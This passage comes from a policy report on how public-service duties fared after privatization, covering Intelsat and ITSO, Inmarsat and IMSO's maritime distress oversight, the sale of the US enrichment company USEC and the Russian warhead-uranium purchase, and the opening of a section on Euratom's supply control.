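Katkin predicted in 2005 that Intelsat's commitment to serve developing countries at protected rates would survive a bankruptcy. The Public Services Agreement did survive, but the contracts that entitled particular customers to service at those rates had already expired in 2019.

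### The purchase by SES

In 2024 SES, a Luxembourg satellite operator, agreed to buy Intelsat for $3.1 billion. ITSO did not oppose the sale, but it asked the FCC for a better approach to its funding. It also wanted assurances that the license conditions would stay in place.

The FCC approved the purchase in an order dated July 11, 2025, though ITSO's annual report gives the date as July 13. The FCC found that the sale would not change Intelsat's obligations under the Public Services Agreement or the license conditions. It also noted that the treaty leaves funding to the agreement. ITSO would have to negotiate with the new owner under the terms that had failed with the previous owner.

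SES completed the purchase on July 17, and this time the negotiations went better. In December it replaced Intelsat's last funding deal with one that pays ITSO $1.2 million a year through fiscal year 2028. ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre la adquisición de Intelsat por SES* (2026) presents the deal as evidence of a much more cooperative relationship. The new amount is still less than ITSO received in 2001, even before adjusting for inflation. The deal also leaves the contingency fund empty, so ITSO would struggle to pay for another arbitration if the relationship worsened.

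ITSO's Assembly met in Washington from September 30 to October 2, 2026. Its *Tentative Working Agenda* included the legal analysis of the bankruptcy question and possible revisions to the agreement with SES. The Assembly confirmed SES's commitment to support ITSO from 2026 to 2028, according to Télé Satellite et Numérique's *ITSO : la France défend la couverture satellitaire de l'outre-mer*.

According to the same article, the public service obligations now rest on the Intelsat subsidiary alone under US law, so member states looked closely at the company's statements of intent. ITSO had described SES itself as "fully bound" by the core principles. The FCC's order is closer to the French account, since it refers to Intelsat's obligations and notes that Intelsat remains the licensee. The difference could matter if SES moved satellites or customers to other parts of its group, because the subsidiary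 would keep the duties but have fewer means of fulfilling them.

### Did weak enforcement do any harm?

Satellite service did not collapse when ITSO lost its funding. In its disputes with Intelsat, ITSO complained about money, missing information and orbital positions at risk, rather than about countries that had lost their connections. It also accepts that other operators now offer global coverage and that satellites in low orbits are expanding access to broadband. Competition may have achieved much of what the members created ITSO to do. If so, the duties mattered less than ITSO suggests, and Intelsat would probably have served most places without them.

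The lack of known violations is good evidence that Intelsat has maintained global coverage, because people would notice if a whole country lost its satellite links. It is much weaker evidence that the company has upheld the other two principles. ITSO would need detailed information about customers and services to find out whether Intelsat treats small customers worse than large ones or has quietly dropped some that it used to protect, and Intelsat stopped providing all the information ITSO needed.

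Some places also still depend on particular satellites. Around the time of the 2026 Assembly, France raised concerns about the future of Intelsat 18 after December 2026. The satellite is essential to France's overseas territories, according to Belzamine's *Télécommunications : la France défend le maintien de la couverture satellitaire mondiale*. France has a national frequency agency to argue its case, but a poorer country with the same problem might have to rely on ITSO.

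The orbital positions may matter more later than they do now. If Intelsat gave one up, a country that used a competitor's satellites might not notice until the competitor left. ITSO thinks any significant loss of positions would be irreversible. It also points out that no other operator has made a comparable commitment to keep capacity available for lifeline users, so competition protects those users only while serving them is profitable.

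## What happened to maritime safety duties when Inmarsat was privatized?

Inmarsat's duty to carry distress calls from ships survived its privatization in 1999, and governments have since approved two other operators to provide the same service. The company's other public duties had disappeared from its contract by 2025. The International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO), which remained in place to supervise Inmarsat, has stronger powers and steadier funding than ITSO. This is probably mainly because shipping law gives satellite operators a commercial reason to stay approved.

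### Why governments founded Inmarsat

In 1973 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, decided to set up a satellite communications system for ships. Governments adopted Inmarsat's founding treaty in 1976, and the organization began operating from London in 1982, according to IMSO's *About* page. Like Intelsat, Inmarsat was a cooperative financed by its signatories. It also sold ordinary communications services, and the revenue helped support a network that ships could use in an emergency.

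IMO then built the Global Maritime Distress and Safety System (GMDSS) partly on Inmarsat's satellites. GMDSS requires ships of at least 300 gross tonnage, and passenger ships with more than twelve passengers, to be able to call for help and receive warnings when they travel internationally or on the open sea. A participating satellite operator must carry distress alerts from ship to shore, from shore to ship and between ships, carry the messages that coordinate a rescue, and broadcast navigation and weather warnings. Its service must be available at all times. In 1988 governments wrote Inmarsat's role into the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety.

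### Why the members privatized it

For its first ten years Inmarsat was the only global operator of mobile satellite communications. Sagar (1998), who was one of Inmarsat's lawyers, describes in *The Privatization of Inmarsat* how the organization then lost opportunities to expand because its investors would not pay for them.

In the early 1990s Inmarsat wanted to offer handheld satellite phones. Its rules required every investor to contribute in proportion to its share, but some refused. They faced unlimited liability if the project failed, and those that mainly served ships had little interest in phones used on land. Inmarsat's council moved the project to a separate company, ICO, which would compete with Inmarsat in some markets. In 1996 the council also turned down a satellite navigation service because many investors did not want to invest more.

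Iridium and Globalstar were planning rival networks. Supporters of privatization could therefore argue that it would protect the distress service, because an organization that could not raise capital might eventually be unable to pay for its public duties.

Many smaller countries still wanted to keep the treaty organization, while other members wanted a company that would compete without special privileges. In 1996 they agreed on five principles for any new structure:

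- continued service for GMDSS
- access without discrimination
- service to all areas that needed it, including rural and remote ones
- peaceful purposes
- fair competition

Inmarsat's member states considered creating a corporation by treaty, but it could not guarantee investors limited liability and would have been hard to list on a stock exchange. In April 1998 they chose an ordinary company under English law, with a small intergovernmental body to supervise it.

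The company took over the business in April 1999. The old investors exchanged their stakes for shares, and no shareholder could own more than 15%, except the US investor, which could temporarily keep about 22%. As with Intelsat, the transfer came well before the treaty amendments took effect, on July 31, 2001 according to LegaCarta's *Convention on the International Mobile Satellite Organization (Inmarsat), As Amended*. The ORBIT Act came too late to cause this privatization. It covered Inmarsat, but the threatened restrictions did not apply to distress and safety services (FCC, 2013).

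### What IMSO can do

The original contract, IMSO's *French Text of the Public Services Agreement* (1999), made the five principles duties of the company. IMSO could seek an injunction if the company breached its duties on safety or discrimination. The company paid for IMSO's secretariat, and the two shared a London address.

IMSO can also veto some changes to the company's constitution. Inmarsat's *Form 20-F* lists one "special rights preference share" in Inmarsat Ventures, a group company, at the end of 2008. Such a share usually lets its holder block particular decisions, and IMSO was probably the holder. Inmarsat and its holding company still need IMSO's written consent to amend certain articles of association, but IMSO has no such veto over a merger or takeover.

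IMSO's *Public Services Agreement*, signed on September 9, 2025, replaced the 1999 contract. Inmarsat must give three years' notice before it changes or ends part of its GMDSS service, and five years' notice before it withdraws completely. In both cases IMO must endorse the plan. IMSO decides, after consulting Inmarsat, what information it needs from the company and how often. Inmarsat must also rehearse, with IMSO present, its plans for restoring a failed service, and report any unexpected interruption within 24 hours. IMSO reports to IMO on the company's performance at least once a year.

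If IMSO suspects that Inmarsat is breaking its obligations, the agreement sets out a series of steps:

1. IMSO and the company try to settle the matter informally.
2. If that fails, IMSO sends a warning letter with a deadline. It can also demand a meeting with the company's most senior executive within ten working days.
3. If the problem continues, IMSO issues a Letter of Non-compliance and gives a copy to IMO's secretary-general.
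4. If the company misses the new deadline, IMSO recommends that IMO keep its recognition of the service under conditions, suspend it or withdraw it.
5. IMO makes a final decision that binds both sides. If it withdraws recognition, the agreement ends automatically.

IMSO can therefore threaten the company with a serious loss without winning a court case or an arbitration. It can still go to arbitration, and the company has to pay the costs, including any of IMSO's legal fees that the arbitrator finds reasonable. But IMSO might have trouble paying its lawyers in the meantime. At the end of 2024 it held £100,000 for legal action to enforce the Inmarsat agreement. IMSO's *General Information and Financial Statements* (2026) show that this fund was gone a year later, after a new agreement replaced the old one.

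### From one supervised company to several

Competition could have ended IMSO's role, because the 1999 agreement allowed for termination once IMO decided that other satellite operators met the GMDSS requirements and certain other conditions were satisfied. Denmark instead proposed extending IMSO's supervision to the new operators, and members discussed this at a working group in January 2003. IMO's representative insisted that every approved operator be subject to the same oversight as Inmarsat.

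The United States disagreed, according to IMSO (2003). It wanted more operators in GMDSS but thought IMO should handle the matter itself. It warned that extra regulation and fees could harm operators or deter them from taking part.

IMSO's members eventually chose wider supervision. The *Convention on the International Mobile Satellite Organization* (2024) requires IMSO to have a public services agreement with every operator that IMO recognizes, and the operators must share IMSO's costs.

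Iridium was the first competitor to join Inmarsat in providing GMDSS services. Inmarsat's *Supplemental disclosure document* (2016) discussed Iridium's plans for such a service in a section on competition. IMO recognized Iridium's service in 2018, and Iridium signed an agreement accepting IMSO's supervision, according to Via Satellite's *Iridium Signs Agreement With IMSO for GMDSS Service Regulation*. The American warning about fees was therefore wrong about Iridium, though the fees may have kept other operators away.

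IMO has also recognized a messaging service that uses China's BeiDou satellites. The Chinese operator paid for IMSO's technical evaluation, but IMSO has not yet issued the Letter of Compliance that would bring its agreement into force. IMSO attributes the delay to "pending implementation issues." IMSO's *Reference Public Services Agreement* (2026), the standard contract for all operators, requires a new operator to pay annual fees only once it receives this letter.

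IMSO now sets operators' fees by formula. Its Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, approves a budget and divides the cost among the operators with agreements in force. In 2025 the operators contributed £1.22 million for GMDSS oversight, and IMSO credited them with £361,000 it had not needed. This gives them less reason to complain, as Intelsat did about ITSO, that the organization is building up reserves at their expense.

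Having several operators also makes IMSO's main sanction more credible. When Inmarsat was the only recognized satellite operator, withdrawing its recognition would have left ships without an approved satellite service. IMO would have been very reluctant to do that, and Inmarsat presumably knew it. Ships could now move to Iridium, although many would need new equipment first.

### Viasat and the duties that disappeared

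The safety duties continued after Viasat, an American satellite company, bought Inmarsat in 2023, because the Inmarsat companies that had accepted them still existed. The 2025 agreement binds Inmarsat Global Limited and its holding company, which must ensure that Inmarsat Global fulfills its duties. Viasat did not sign the agreement. As with SES and Intelsat, the duties could become harder to fulfill if Viasat moved assets out of Inmarsat Global.

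The 2025 agreement kept only the first of the five duties from 1999, the one on GMDSS. Inmarsat no longer has a contractual duty to IMSO to avoid discriminating by nationality, operate only for peaceful purposes, compete fairly, or try to serve rural and remote areas of developing countries. It must still obey ordinary competition law. The new agreement was meant to bring Inmarsat's obligations into line with the standard contract for all operators, so adding competitors seems to have reduced the oversight to the duties they could all share.

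Governments had been losing interest in the wider duties for some time. In 2003 some delegations worried that Denmark's proposal would force operators to serve everyone, and Canada questioned whether IMSO needed to help with remote areas when other agencies already did. Under the current treaty, IMSO should try to help operators reach these areas, but the operators have no obligation to try to reach them.

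Aviation lost some protection even earlier, when the amendments that privatized Inmarsat removed references to aircraft safety communications from its treaty. The UN's civil aviation agency had to negotiate a separate agreement in 2000 so that IMSO would make sure the company took the agency's standards into account.

### Why has IMSO had more success than ITSO?

Eutelsat's privatization also left an oversight body, the European Telecommunications Satellite Organization (EUTELSAT IGO), with 49 member states. It makes sure that Eutelsat follows the basic principles in the organization's treaty and protects the members' collective rights to orbital positions and radio frequencies. In December 2025 the heads of IMSO, ITSO and EUTELSAT IGO met in Paris and noted that their organizations differed in funding and in their means of making companies comply (ITSO, 2025).

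The contrast between IMSO and ITSO is especially clear:

| | IMSO | ITSO |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty it supervises | Distress and safety communications at sea | Global coverage, lifeline service and access without discrimination |
| Companies | Inmarsat and Iridium, with BeiDou's operator pending | Intelsat |
| How it gets its budget | The Assembly approves it and divides the cost among operators | Negotiation with the company |
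| Strongest sanction | IMO can withdraw recognition | Arbitration |
| Company's right to leave | Five years' notice, with IMO's endorsement | None |

Inmarsat's and Intelsat's duties both come from treaties, so that alone can't explain the difference. But SOLAS also binds ships. A shipowner that relies on satellites to meet the GMDSS rules has to use a service that IMO recognizes, so an operator that loses recognition loses customers. Few of Intelsat's customers would leave just because ITSO was unhappy with the company.

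The arrival of Iridium and BeiDou supports this explanation. Both operators sought recognition even though it would bring supervision and annual fees, which suggests they expected the benefits to outweigh both.

The five duties in the 1999 agreement all applied to the same company, with the same owners and supervisor, but only the safety duty lasted. Cooperative owners and steady funding therefore can't fully explain why it survived. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the duty to serve remote areas was much vaguer. Governments may also have cared more about safety at sea, which would also explain why they wrote it into shipping law.

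Funding still affects how well a supervisor works. ITSO points out that IMSO gets its money in full at the beginning of the year, while in July 2025 Intelsat began paying ITSO in monthly installments. IMSO spent £943,000 (roughly $1.2 million) on GMDSS oversight in 2025, about the same as SES has agreed to pay ITSO each year. IMSO also earns money by auditing the international system for tracking ships, which brought in about a third of its revenue in 2025.

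Eutelsat, with its seven agreed amendments, is the best evidence that cooperative owners matter. ITSO's position also improved when SES bought Intelsat, even though ITSO's powers stayed the same. But cooperation may end when a company changes owners or runs short of money. IMSO is less exposed to this risk because its operators have a continuing commercial reason to cooperate.

### How good is the evidence that IMSO works?

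IMSO is in much better shape than ITSO. It has 112 member states and ran a surplus of £157,000 in 2025, after a loss of £98,000 in 2024. These figures show that it can pay its bills, but they don't measure whether ships can always get a call through in an emergency.

The warning letters and Letters of Non-compliance are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether IMSO has caught many problems or few. IMO's members get better information from IMSO's annual reports on each operator. The discussion of GMDSS oversight in the public accounts for 2025 covers procedures and meetings but gives no figures on outages. IMSO did not establish its formal procedure for recording and analyzing service incidents until that year, 26 years after it began supervising Inmarsat.

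IMSO was also slow to put all operators on the same terms. IMO's representative called for this in 2003, but Inmarsat kept its original agreement until September 2025.

IMSO doesn't appear to have faced the bankruptcy of a company it supervised, which was the hardest test for ITSO. If Inmarsat became insolvent, it would have to consult IMSO about finding another company to take over the service and the fees. If no suitable company came forward, IMSO could end the agreement, but it could not keep the service running because it has no satellites. The remaining operators would then have to pay for IMSO's GMDSS work, and ships that relied on Inmarsat would have to find another way to call for help.

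## What happened when the United States sold its uranium enrichment business?

The United States sold its uranium enrichment business to private investors in July 1998, and it didn't need any other government's consent to do so. The new company, USEC, had to buy reactor fuel that Russia made from dismantled nuclear warheads, a public duty at least as important as Inmarsat's. It did so until the program finished in 2013, but by then both of the plants it was supposed to keep running had stopped enriching uranium. USEC went bankrupt in 2014, and the federal government is now paying to rebuild the industry.

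### From weapons plants to a government corporation

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs use. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapons need more than 90%. The same process can reach both levels, so a country that can enrich uranium for electricity can already do one of the hardest steps in building a bomb.

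The US government built enrichment plants at Paducah, Kentucky, and near Portsmouth, Ohio, in the 1950s, when it had a monopoly on nuclear materials. By the 1960s the military no longer needed them for bombs, and they switched to making reactor fuel, according to the House Commerce Committee hearing *Privatization of the U.S. Enrichment Corporation* (2000). President Nixon wanted to sell the business as early as 1969.

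The enrichment business had competitors long before it was sold, as Intelsat did. A USEC spokesman says in Government Executive's *Meltdown* that the United States had the whole world market until the 1970s, when it could no longer meet growing demand and other countries built their own plants. By the 1990s the United States was competing with Urenco (a British, Dutch and German consortium), the French company Eurodif, and Russia.

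In the Energy Policy Act of 1992, Congress moved the business from the Department of Energy to a new government-owned corporation, the United States Enrichment Corporation, or USEC. The corporation started work in July 1993, leasing the two plants from the department. Congress told it to make a profit and prepare for a sale. It paid the Treasury a dividend of $120 million in both 1995 and 1996.

The USEC Privatization Act followed in 1996. The United States Code's *United States Enrichment Corporation Privatization* (2014) contains its conditions for a sale. The sale had to provide for the company's long-term viability, the continued operation of both plants, and a reliable and economical domestic source of uranium mining, conversion and enrichment. (Conversion turns mined uranium into the form that enrichment plants use.) The Treasury was to seek the highest price that these aims allowed.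 For three years, no shareholder could control more than 10% of the votes. The Department of Energy kept the facilities needed to make highly enriched uranium, so the company could not make material for bombs.

It was hard to judge in advance whether a sale would meet these conditions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to consider whether the country would still have a reliable domestic supplier. Representative Bart Stupak told the 2000 hearing that the NRC had relied on USEC's investment-grade credit rating. Rating agencies downgraded USEC to junk status 19 months after the sale.

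### What the Treasury received

USEC's board considered offers from two defense and nuclear companies, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics, but chose to sell shares to the public. The offering closed on July 28, 1998. USEC put the government's total proceeds at more than $3 billion. GAO's *Implications of the U.S. Purchase of Russian Highly Enriched Uranium* (2000) breaks this down:

- nearly $1.4 billion from selling shares
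- $500 million that USEC borrowed and paid to the government
- about $1.2 billion in cash that USEC had held in Treasury accounts

The $1.2 billion already belonged to a government corporation, so the sale itself brought in only about $1.9 billion. USEC had taken out the loan because the rival bids were worth more than the shares alone would raise, and the loan left it with interest costs of about $40 million a year.

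Even $1.9 billion overstates what investors paid for the enrichment business, because the sale included about 73 million pounds of natural uranium that the Department of Energy had given USEC, well over half of it in the last four months before the sale. The economist Joseph Stiglitz told the hearing that the uranium's value should be subtracted, leaving around $900 million. Another witness, Shelby Brewer, thought the usual $1 billion estimate of that value was much too high, because selling so much uranium quickly would make the price collapse.

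The government also kept nearly all the liabilities from before the sale, including the cost of cleaning up and eventually dismantling the plants. It continued to rent the plants to USEC for a nominal sum and to resell it electricity for less than 2 cents per kilowatt-hour. The investors therefore bought a business with valuable contracts and subsidized costs, but few of its old liabilities.

GAO had warned in 1995 that a sale might be a bad deal for taxpayers. It estimated that USEC was worth $2.8 billion to $3.5 billion if the government kept it, but would sell for only $1.7 billion to $2.2 billion. The gap came mostly from the discount rate. GAO valued future profits under government ownership using the government's borrowing cost, which is lower than the return private investors demand, and a lower rate makes future profits worth more today. The estimated loss would be smaller, or zero,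 if the government's rate also reflected the risk of owning a business.

USEC's managers had personal reasons to prefer a share offering to a sale to Lockheed Martin or General Atomics. Both companies had their own management teams and would probably have replaced USEC's, according to The Nation's *Insider Enrichment*. The chief executive, William Timbers, received a waiver from conflict-of-interest rules to take part in the debate. After the sale, his salary rose from $325,000 to $600,000, not counting bonuses and stock.

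### The Russian purchase and USEC's incentives

In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from Russian warheads, enough for about 20,000 weapons, over 20 years. Russia would dilute it to reactor grade before shipping it. Both governments expected Russia to earn about $12 billion, paid for by the electric utilities that would buy the fuel. The program would remove bomb material from Russia, which was struggling to guard it, and give the country's nuclear cities an income.

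The US government made USEC its only agent for buying and reselling the Russian fuel. This was convenient because USEC had most of the customers, and it made USEC more valuable to investors. But Russia was one of USEC's main competitors, and its fuel displaced fuel that USEC could make itself.

Falkenrath (1996), in *The HEU Deal and the U.S. Enrichment Corporation*, calculated how much buying the Russian fuel cost USEC. The effort needed to enrich uranium is measured in separative work units (SWU). USEC could produce a SWU for about $60 because of its subsidies, but the United States had agreed to pay Russia $82. Demand was flat, so USEC could not sell the Russian fuel in addition to its own. Each Russian SWU therefore reduced its profit by about $22, which would total $121 million a year at the planned annual rate of 5.5 million SWU.

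USEC acted on this incentive even before the sale. In July 1996, Russia offered to dilute 18 tons of weapons uranium for delivery in 1997. USEC agreed to take fuel from only 12 tons, and asked US officials to approve the lower amount without telling them about Russia's offer. Officials found out and pressed for more, but USEC took fuel from only 13.4 tons in 1997.

Public ownership alone evidently didn't remove the conflict of interest, because the government had told USEC to behave like a business. Falkenrath argued for keeping USEC because the government could order a state company to accept lower profits for national security. Private shareholders would have good reason to resist such an order.

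### The warnings before the sale

Stiglitz had opposed the sale inside the government. He was on President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers from 1993 to 1997, first as a member and then as its chairman. He later told Congress that the sale had "serious, large downside risks, and virtually no upside gains."

His main concern was that a private USEC would try to slow the flow of Russian fuel. He doubted that regulators or the threat of appointing another agent could prevent this. He also thought that turning USEC into a corporation had already made it more efficient, so selling it would add little. He didn't expect competition to produce the usual benefits of privatization, because the market had only a few suppliers and all of USEC's competitors had substantial public ownership.

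Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had proposed the Russian purchase in 1991. In *Privatizing U.S. National Security*, a late 1998 article for the Arms Control Association, he calculated that USEC's profits would roughly triple if the purchase ended completely. USEC's plants were most efficient at about 13 million SWU a year. USEC sold 11 to 13 million, and Russia would soon supply 5.5 million of them, so the plants would run far below that level and spread their fixed costs over fewer SWU.

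Neff also warned officials in May 1998 about the uranium that the Department of Energy was giving to USEC. Under the 1996 Act, USEC paid Russia only for enrichment, and Russia received an equivalent amount of natural uranium to sell for itself. Trade restrictions already made that uranium difficult to sell, and USEC was now planning to sell tens of millions of pounds of its own uranium into the same market. Three Western companies that had provisionally agreed to buy Russia's uranium reconsidered their offer.

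Officials went ahead with the sale, and the Russian purchase nearly collapsed five weeks later. On September 2, President Yeltsin told Clinton that Russia would pull out. Clinton persuaded him to wait, and in October Congress provided $325 million, about a sixth of what the government had just earned by selling USEC, to buy the natural uranium from the previous two years' deliveries. The trade restrictions were partly to blame, but the government had made the problem worse by giving uranium to USEC to raise the company's value.

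### Was USEC losing money on Russian fuel?

In the fall of 1999 USEC asked the government for $200 million over two years and said it might otherwise resign as agent. One of its lobbyists warned the White House that USEC's legal obligations to its shareholders might force it to leave. Timbers told Congress in April 2000 that USEC was selling Russian fuel for less than it paid.

GAO disagreed with Timbers. Market prices had fallen below what USEC paid Russia, but USEC made most of its sales under older contracts at higher prices. It was still making money on Russian fuel, though less than it had told investors to expect. Timbers' claim would have been right if he had meant only new contracts.

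Neff, in *Decision Time for the HEU Deal*, estimated that USEC had made about $30 per SWU on Russian fuel until 2000. This was partly because USEC collected the repayment of old government advances to Russia, in the form of discounts. The purchase could look like a loss or a profit depending on the comparison:

| Comparison | Effect on USEC per SWU |
|---|---|
| Buying from Russia at $82 instead of producing at $60 (mid-1990s) | $22 less profit |
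| Reselling under older contracts (until 2000) | About $30 profit |
| Buying at about $87 and reselling at the new-contract price of about $80 (late 2000) | About $7 loss |
| Buying at $90.42 and reselling at $105 (2001) | About $15 profit |

The $60 production cost was also misleading by 1999. Producing one SWU at USEC's plants took about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour added $25 to the cost. USEC could make a little more fuel with cheap power. But to replace all the Russian fuel, it would have had to buy much more electricity at higher prices, and Neff thought this would have cost more than buying from Russia.

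The Secretary of Energy told USEC that its data did not justify the request and that its real need might be "much lower, or zero." Officials began interviewing companies that could replace USEC. In December 1999 the company dropped the threat without receiving any money, saying that it would lose more in the long run by giving up the role.

### How well did the government supervise USEC?

Two months before the sale, Clinton had created the Enrichment Oversight Committee to supervise the private company. An official from the National Security Council chaired it, and about a dozen agencies took part. The committee had to meet at least quarterly, monitor USEC's dealings with Russia, and establish procedures for appointing a different agent.

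GAO found that the committee had no such procedures when USEC threatened to resign, and still had none a year later. The committee met informally and kept no minutes. It also had to report on the health of the domestic uranium industry. In 1998 and 1999 it said the Russian purchase had done no serious harm, but GAO could not tell what evidence this was based on. In 2000 it concluded the opposite, after uranium prices had been falling for several years.

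The committee shared ITSO's problem of relying on the company it supervised for information. A Department of Energy official said the department couldn't properly check USEC's request for $200 million because USEC had not provided enough data. USEC said it had supplied everything the committee asked for.

The Department of Energy thought GAO was too concerned with procedure. If USEC had resigned in December 1999, it would still have had to buy Russian fuel through the end of 2000, so officials would have had about a year to find a replacement. The interviews with other companies also seem to have helped persuade USEC to back down. Oversight worked reasonably well here, even without a plan, because the government had a credible alternative. GAO worried that the government might not have a year if USEC suddenly became unable to do the job.

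The NRC had a stronger power. The law barred it from certifying USEC's plants if doing so would harm the reliable supply of domestic enrichment. The NRC investigated USEC's finances after the credit downgrade. But USEC was the only domestic supplier, so the NRC concluded that withdrawing the certificate would itself harm the supply, and it took no action.

### Closing the plants

USEC had agreed with the Treasury not to close either plant before January 2005, except in certain circumstances, such as its credit rating falling below investment grade. The rating fell below that level in February 2000, and in June USEC announced that it would stop enriching uranium at Portsmouth. Richard Miller, an analyst for the plant workers' union, accused USEC of buying back its own shares to lower the rating, but its falling profits could also explain the downgrade.

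USEC's plan for a modern replacement had already failed. Before the sale, Timbers had told the board that the company's future depended on AVLIS, a laser enrichment technology on which the Department of Energy had spent more than $1.7 billion. Lockheed Martin and General Atomics doubted that it would work commercially. USEC suspended AVLIS in June 1999, less than a year after the sale. This left the company with plants that relied on nearly 50-year-old technology and used far more electricity than its competitors' centrifuges.

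The duty to protect domestic uranium mining was also poorly met. USEC's revenue from selling natural uranium rose from $26 million in fiscal 1997 to $102 million in fiscal 2000, while prices fell. American uranium production dropped 23% between 1995 and 1999. Mining companies blamed USEC for much of the damage, though at least one industry official pointed to cheap foreign uranium.

USEC defended its record in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. It had cut its workforce by a quarter and was closing a plant it couldn't afford to run at a fraction of its capacity. USEC argued that a government body would have found these changes far more difficult, and that taxpayers would have been paying hundreds of millions of dollars to operate plants they didn't need. It also argued that the Russian purchase would have depended on uncertain public funding if the government had stayed in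 charge.

USEC was probably right about the politics of closing a plant. Falkenrath had predicted that USEC would avoid closing one while Congress was considering the sale, because members from Ohio or Kentucky would object. But taxpayers still paid part of the cost after privatization. In October 2000 the Department of Energy announced that it would spend $630 million on measures that included keeping Portsmouth ready to restart for five years. USEC had also promised to keep the plants open, so the ease with which it closed one is not a complete defense.

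### Who was right?

The Russian purchase was completed despite nearly everyone's doubts, with the last of the 500 tons arriving in December 2013. The critics were right about USEC's incentives, but they underestimated how well the arrangement could survive them. The US government had stepped in with money in 1998 and called USEC's bluff in 1999. In 2002 the US and Russian governments approved prices that would follow the market.

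USEC's incentives had also changed. By 2000, Russian fuel made up about half of its sales, and by 2001 it was cheaper than fuel from Paducah, which cost around $105 to $110 per SWU to produce. USEC now wanted to keep buying the Russian fuel at as low a price as possible. Neff's warning in 2001 therefore differed from his warning in 1998. He now feared that USEC would bargain too hard with Russia, and that a private company with access to cheap imports would have little reason to keep its last plant open. As with distress calls at sea, the company kept up the public duty it had a commercial reason to fulfill, which was buying the Russian fuel.

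Paducah stopped enriching uranium in May 2013. USEC filed for bankruptcy in March 2014 and emerged that September as Centrus Energy, which mainly resold fuel that other companies had enriched, much of it in Russia. Miller had told Congress in 2000 that USEC might become a uranium broker, and that both plants would probably close before anything replaced them. USEC became mainly a broker, and both plants closed, though about ten years later than he expected. He was wrong about the replacement, because Urenco started enriching uranium at a new centrifuge plant in New Mexico in 2010, before Paducah closed.

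It is less clear that privatization caused the decline. The plants would have been old and expensive under any owner, and the Department of Energy, not a private company, had spent $1.7 billion on AVLIS. A government-owned USEC might well have closed Portsmouth too. But the government could have paid for a new plant on security grounds, even at a loss. The private USEC needed investors to build one, and its debts and poor credit rating made them hard to find.

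### Has the state taken enrichment back?

By 2026 Urenco's New Mexico plant was the only commercial enrichment plant operating in the United States, according to Power Magazine. The United States had sold its own enrichment company and come to rely for domestic production on one in which the British and Dutch governments each own a third.

The United States also still relied on Russia. Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024, after the invasion of Ukraine, but allowed waivers until the start of 2028. The country imports 20 to 25% of its enriched uranium from Russia, according to Department of Energy figures reported in EconoTimes' *Centrus Begins Shipping Equipment for Ohio Uranium Expansion* (2026). The government had encouraged this trade in the 1990s to get rid of Russian warheads, and the imports continued after the uranium from those warheads ran out.

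In January 2026 the department announced $2.7 billion over ten years to expand domestic enrichment, in a release reproduced by Powering It All's *Centrus Awarded $900M for Uranium Enrichment* (2026). Centrus won $900 million of this to expand its centrifuge plant at Piketon, Ohio, on the site of the old Portsmouth plant. The $2.7 billion is more than the $1.9 billion the government earned from the 1998 sale, but less after adjusting for inflation.

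The plant will produce high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5 and 20% uranium-235 and is meant for new types of reactors. Nuclear News' *DOE contract boosts Centrus's HALEU goals as Urenco continues LEU expansion* (2026) reports that the final contract, signed in July, could reach $1.07 billion if the Department of Energy also buys some of the fuel. Centrus expects the first new capacity by 2029 and plans to eventually make 12 metric tons of HALEU a year. Production so far has been small. Centrus reported a total of more than 1,900 kilograms under its earlier contract, but the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Centrus finalizes HALEU contract with the Department of Energy* (2026) questions whether it had made the last 1,000.

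Centrus depends heavily on this money. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $55.5 million, according to Centrus Energy's *Centrus Reports Third Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), so the award equals about four years of sales at that rate. But Centrus is also raising private capital. In September it priced a $500 million offering of shares and warrants, according to its *Centrus Announces Pricing of $500 Million Underwritten Public Offering* (2026).

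The government is now a funder, a customer and Centrus's landlord, and the NRC still regulates enrichment. But private companies operate the plants and compete with each other, and no one has an exclusive right to enrich uranium, so this is not a return to state control in the sense used here. If Centrus performs badly, the government can withhold later payments or refuse to buy more fuel. It cannot simply order Centrus to put national security ahead of its shareholders, the power Falkenrath thought the government would lose by selling USEC.

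## How did Euratom's control over nuclear fuel supply weaken?

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) still has the legal control over nuclear fuel that European governments gave it in 1957. Its Supply Agency has the exclusive right to conclude contracts for the uranium that European reactors use. But in 1960 the Agency began letting buyers of natural uranium choose their own suppliers and negotiate their own terms, and from 1965 France bypassed it. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1971 that the Agency's powers were still in force. The ruling changed little at the time, but in the 1990s the Agency used those powers to limit purchases from the former Soviet Union.

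### What the treaty gave the Community

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Euratom treaty. They agreed to a common supply policy that would give every user equal access to nuclear materials, and the Supply Agency would carry it out. The Agency has its own finances and legal personality, but the Commission, the Community's executive, can give it directives and veto its decisions.

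The treaty gave the Agency a *right of option* on nuclear materials produced in the member countries, meaning it could buy them before anyone else. This right matters most when materials are scarce and somebody has to ration them.

The Agency's exclusive right to conclude supply contracts was broader, because it also covered imports. Users would tell the Agency what they needed, producers would tell it what they could offer, and the Agency would match supply to demand. A user could buy directly from abroad only if the Commission found that the Agency could not deliver within a reasonable time, or could do so only at an excessive price. A company that sent its uranium away for processing and got it back was also exempt, and only had to notify the Agency.

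The Community owns the *special fissile materials* in civil use, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. But anyone who lawfully holds the material has an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to safety rules, the Agency's right of option and checks that nobody diverts it from its declared use. A utility can therefore burn the fuel without asking the Community's permission. In daily practice, the Community's legal title mattered much less than the requirement that the Agency conclude every supply contract.

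### The shortage that did not come

Governments had high hopes for nuclear power in the 1950s. According to Wolf's *Euratom, the European Court of Justice, and the Limits of Nuclear Integration* (2011), Jean Monnet, one of the founders of European integration, strongly preferred Euratom to the European Economic Community. He and others thought nuclear energy could solve all energy supply problems. If they were right, many countries would soon compete for uranium, and Europe would depend on outside suppliers for much of it.

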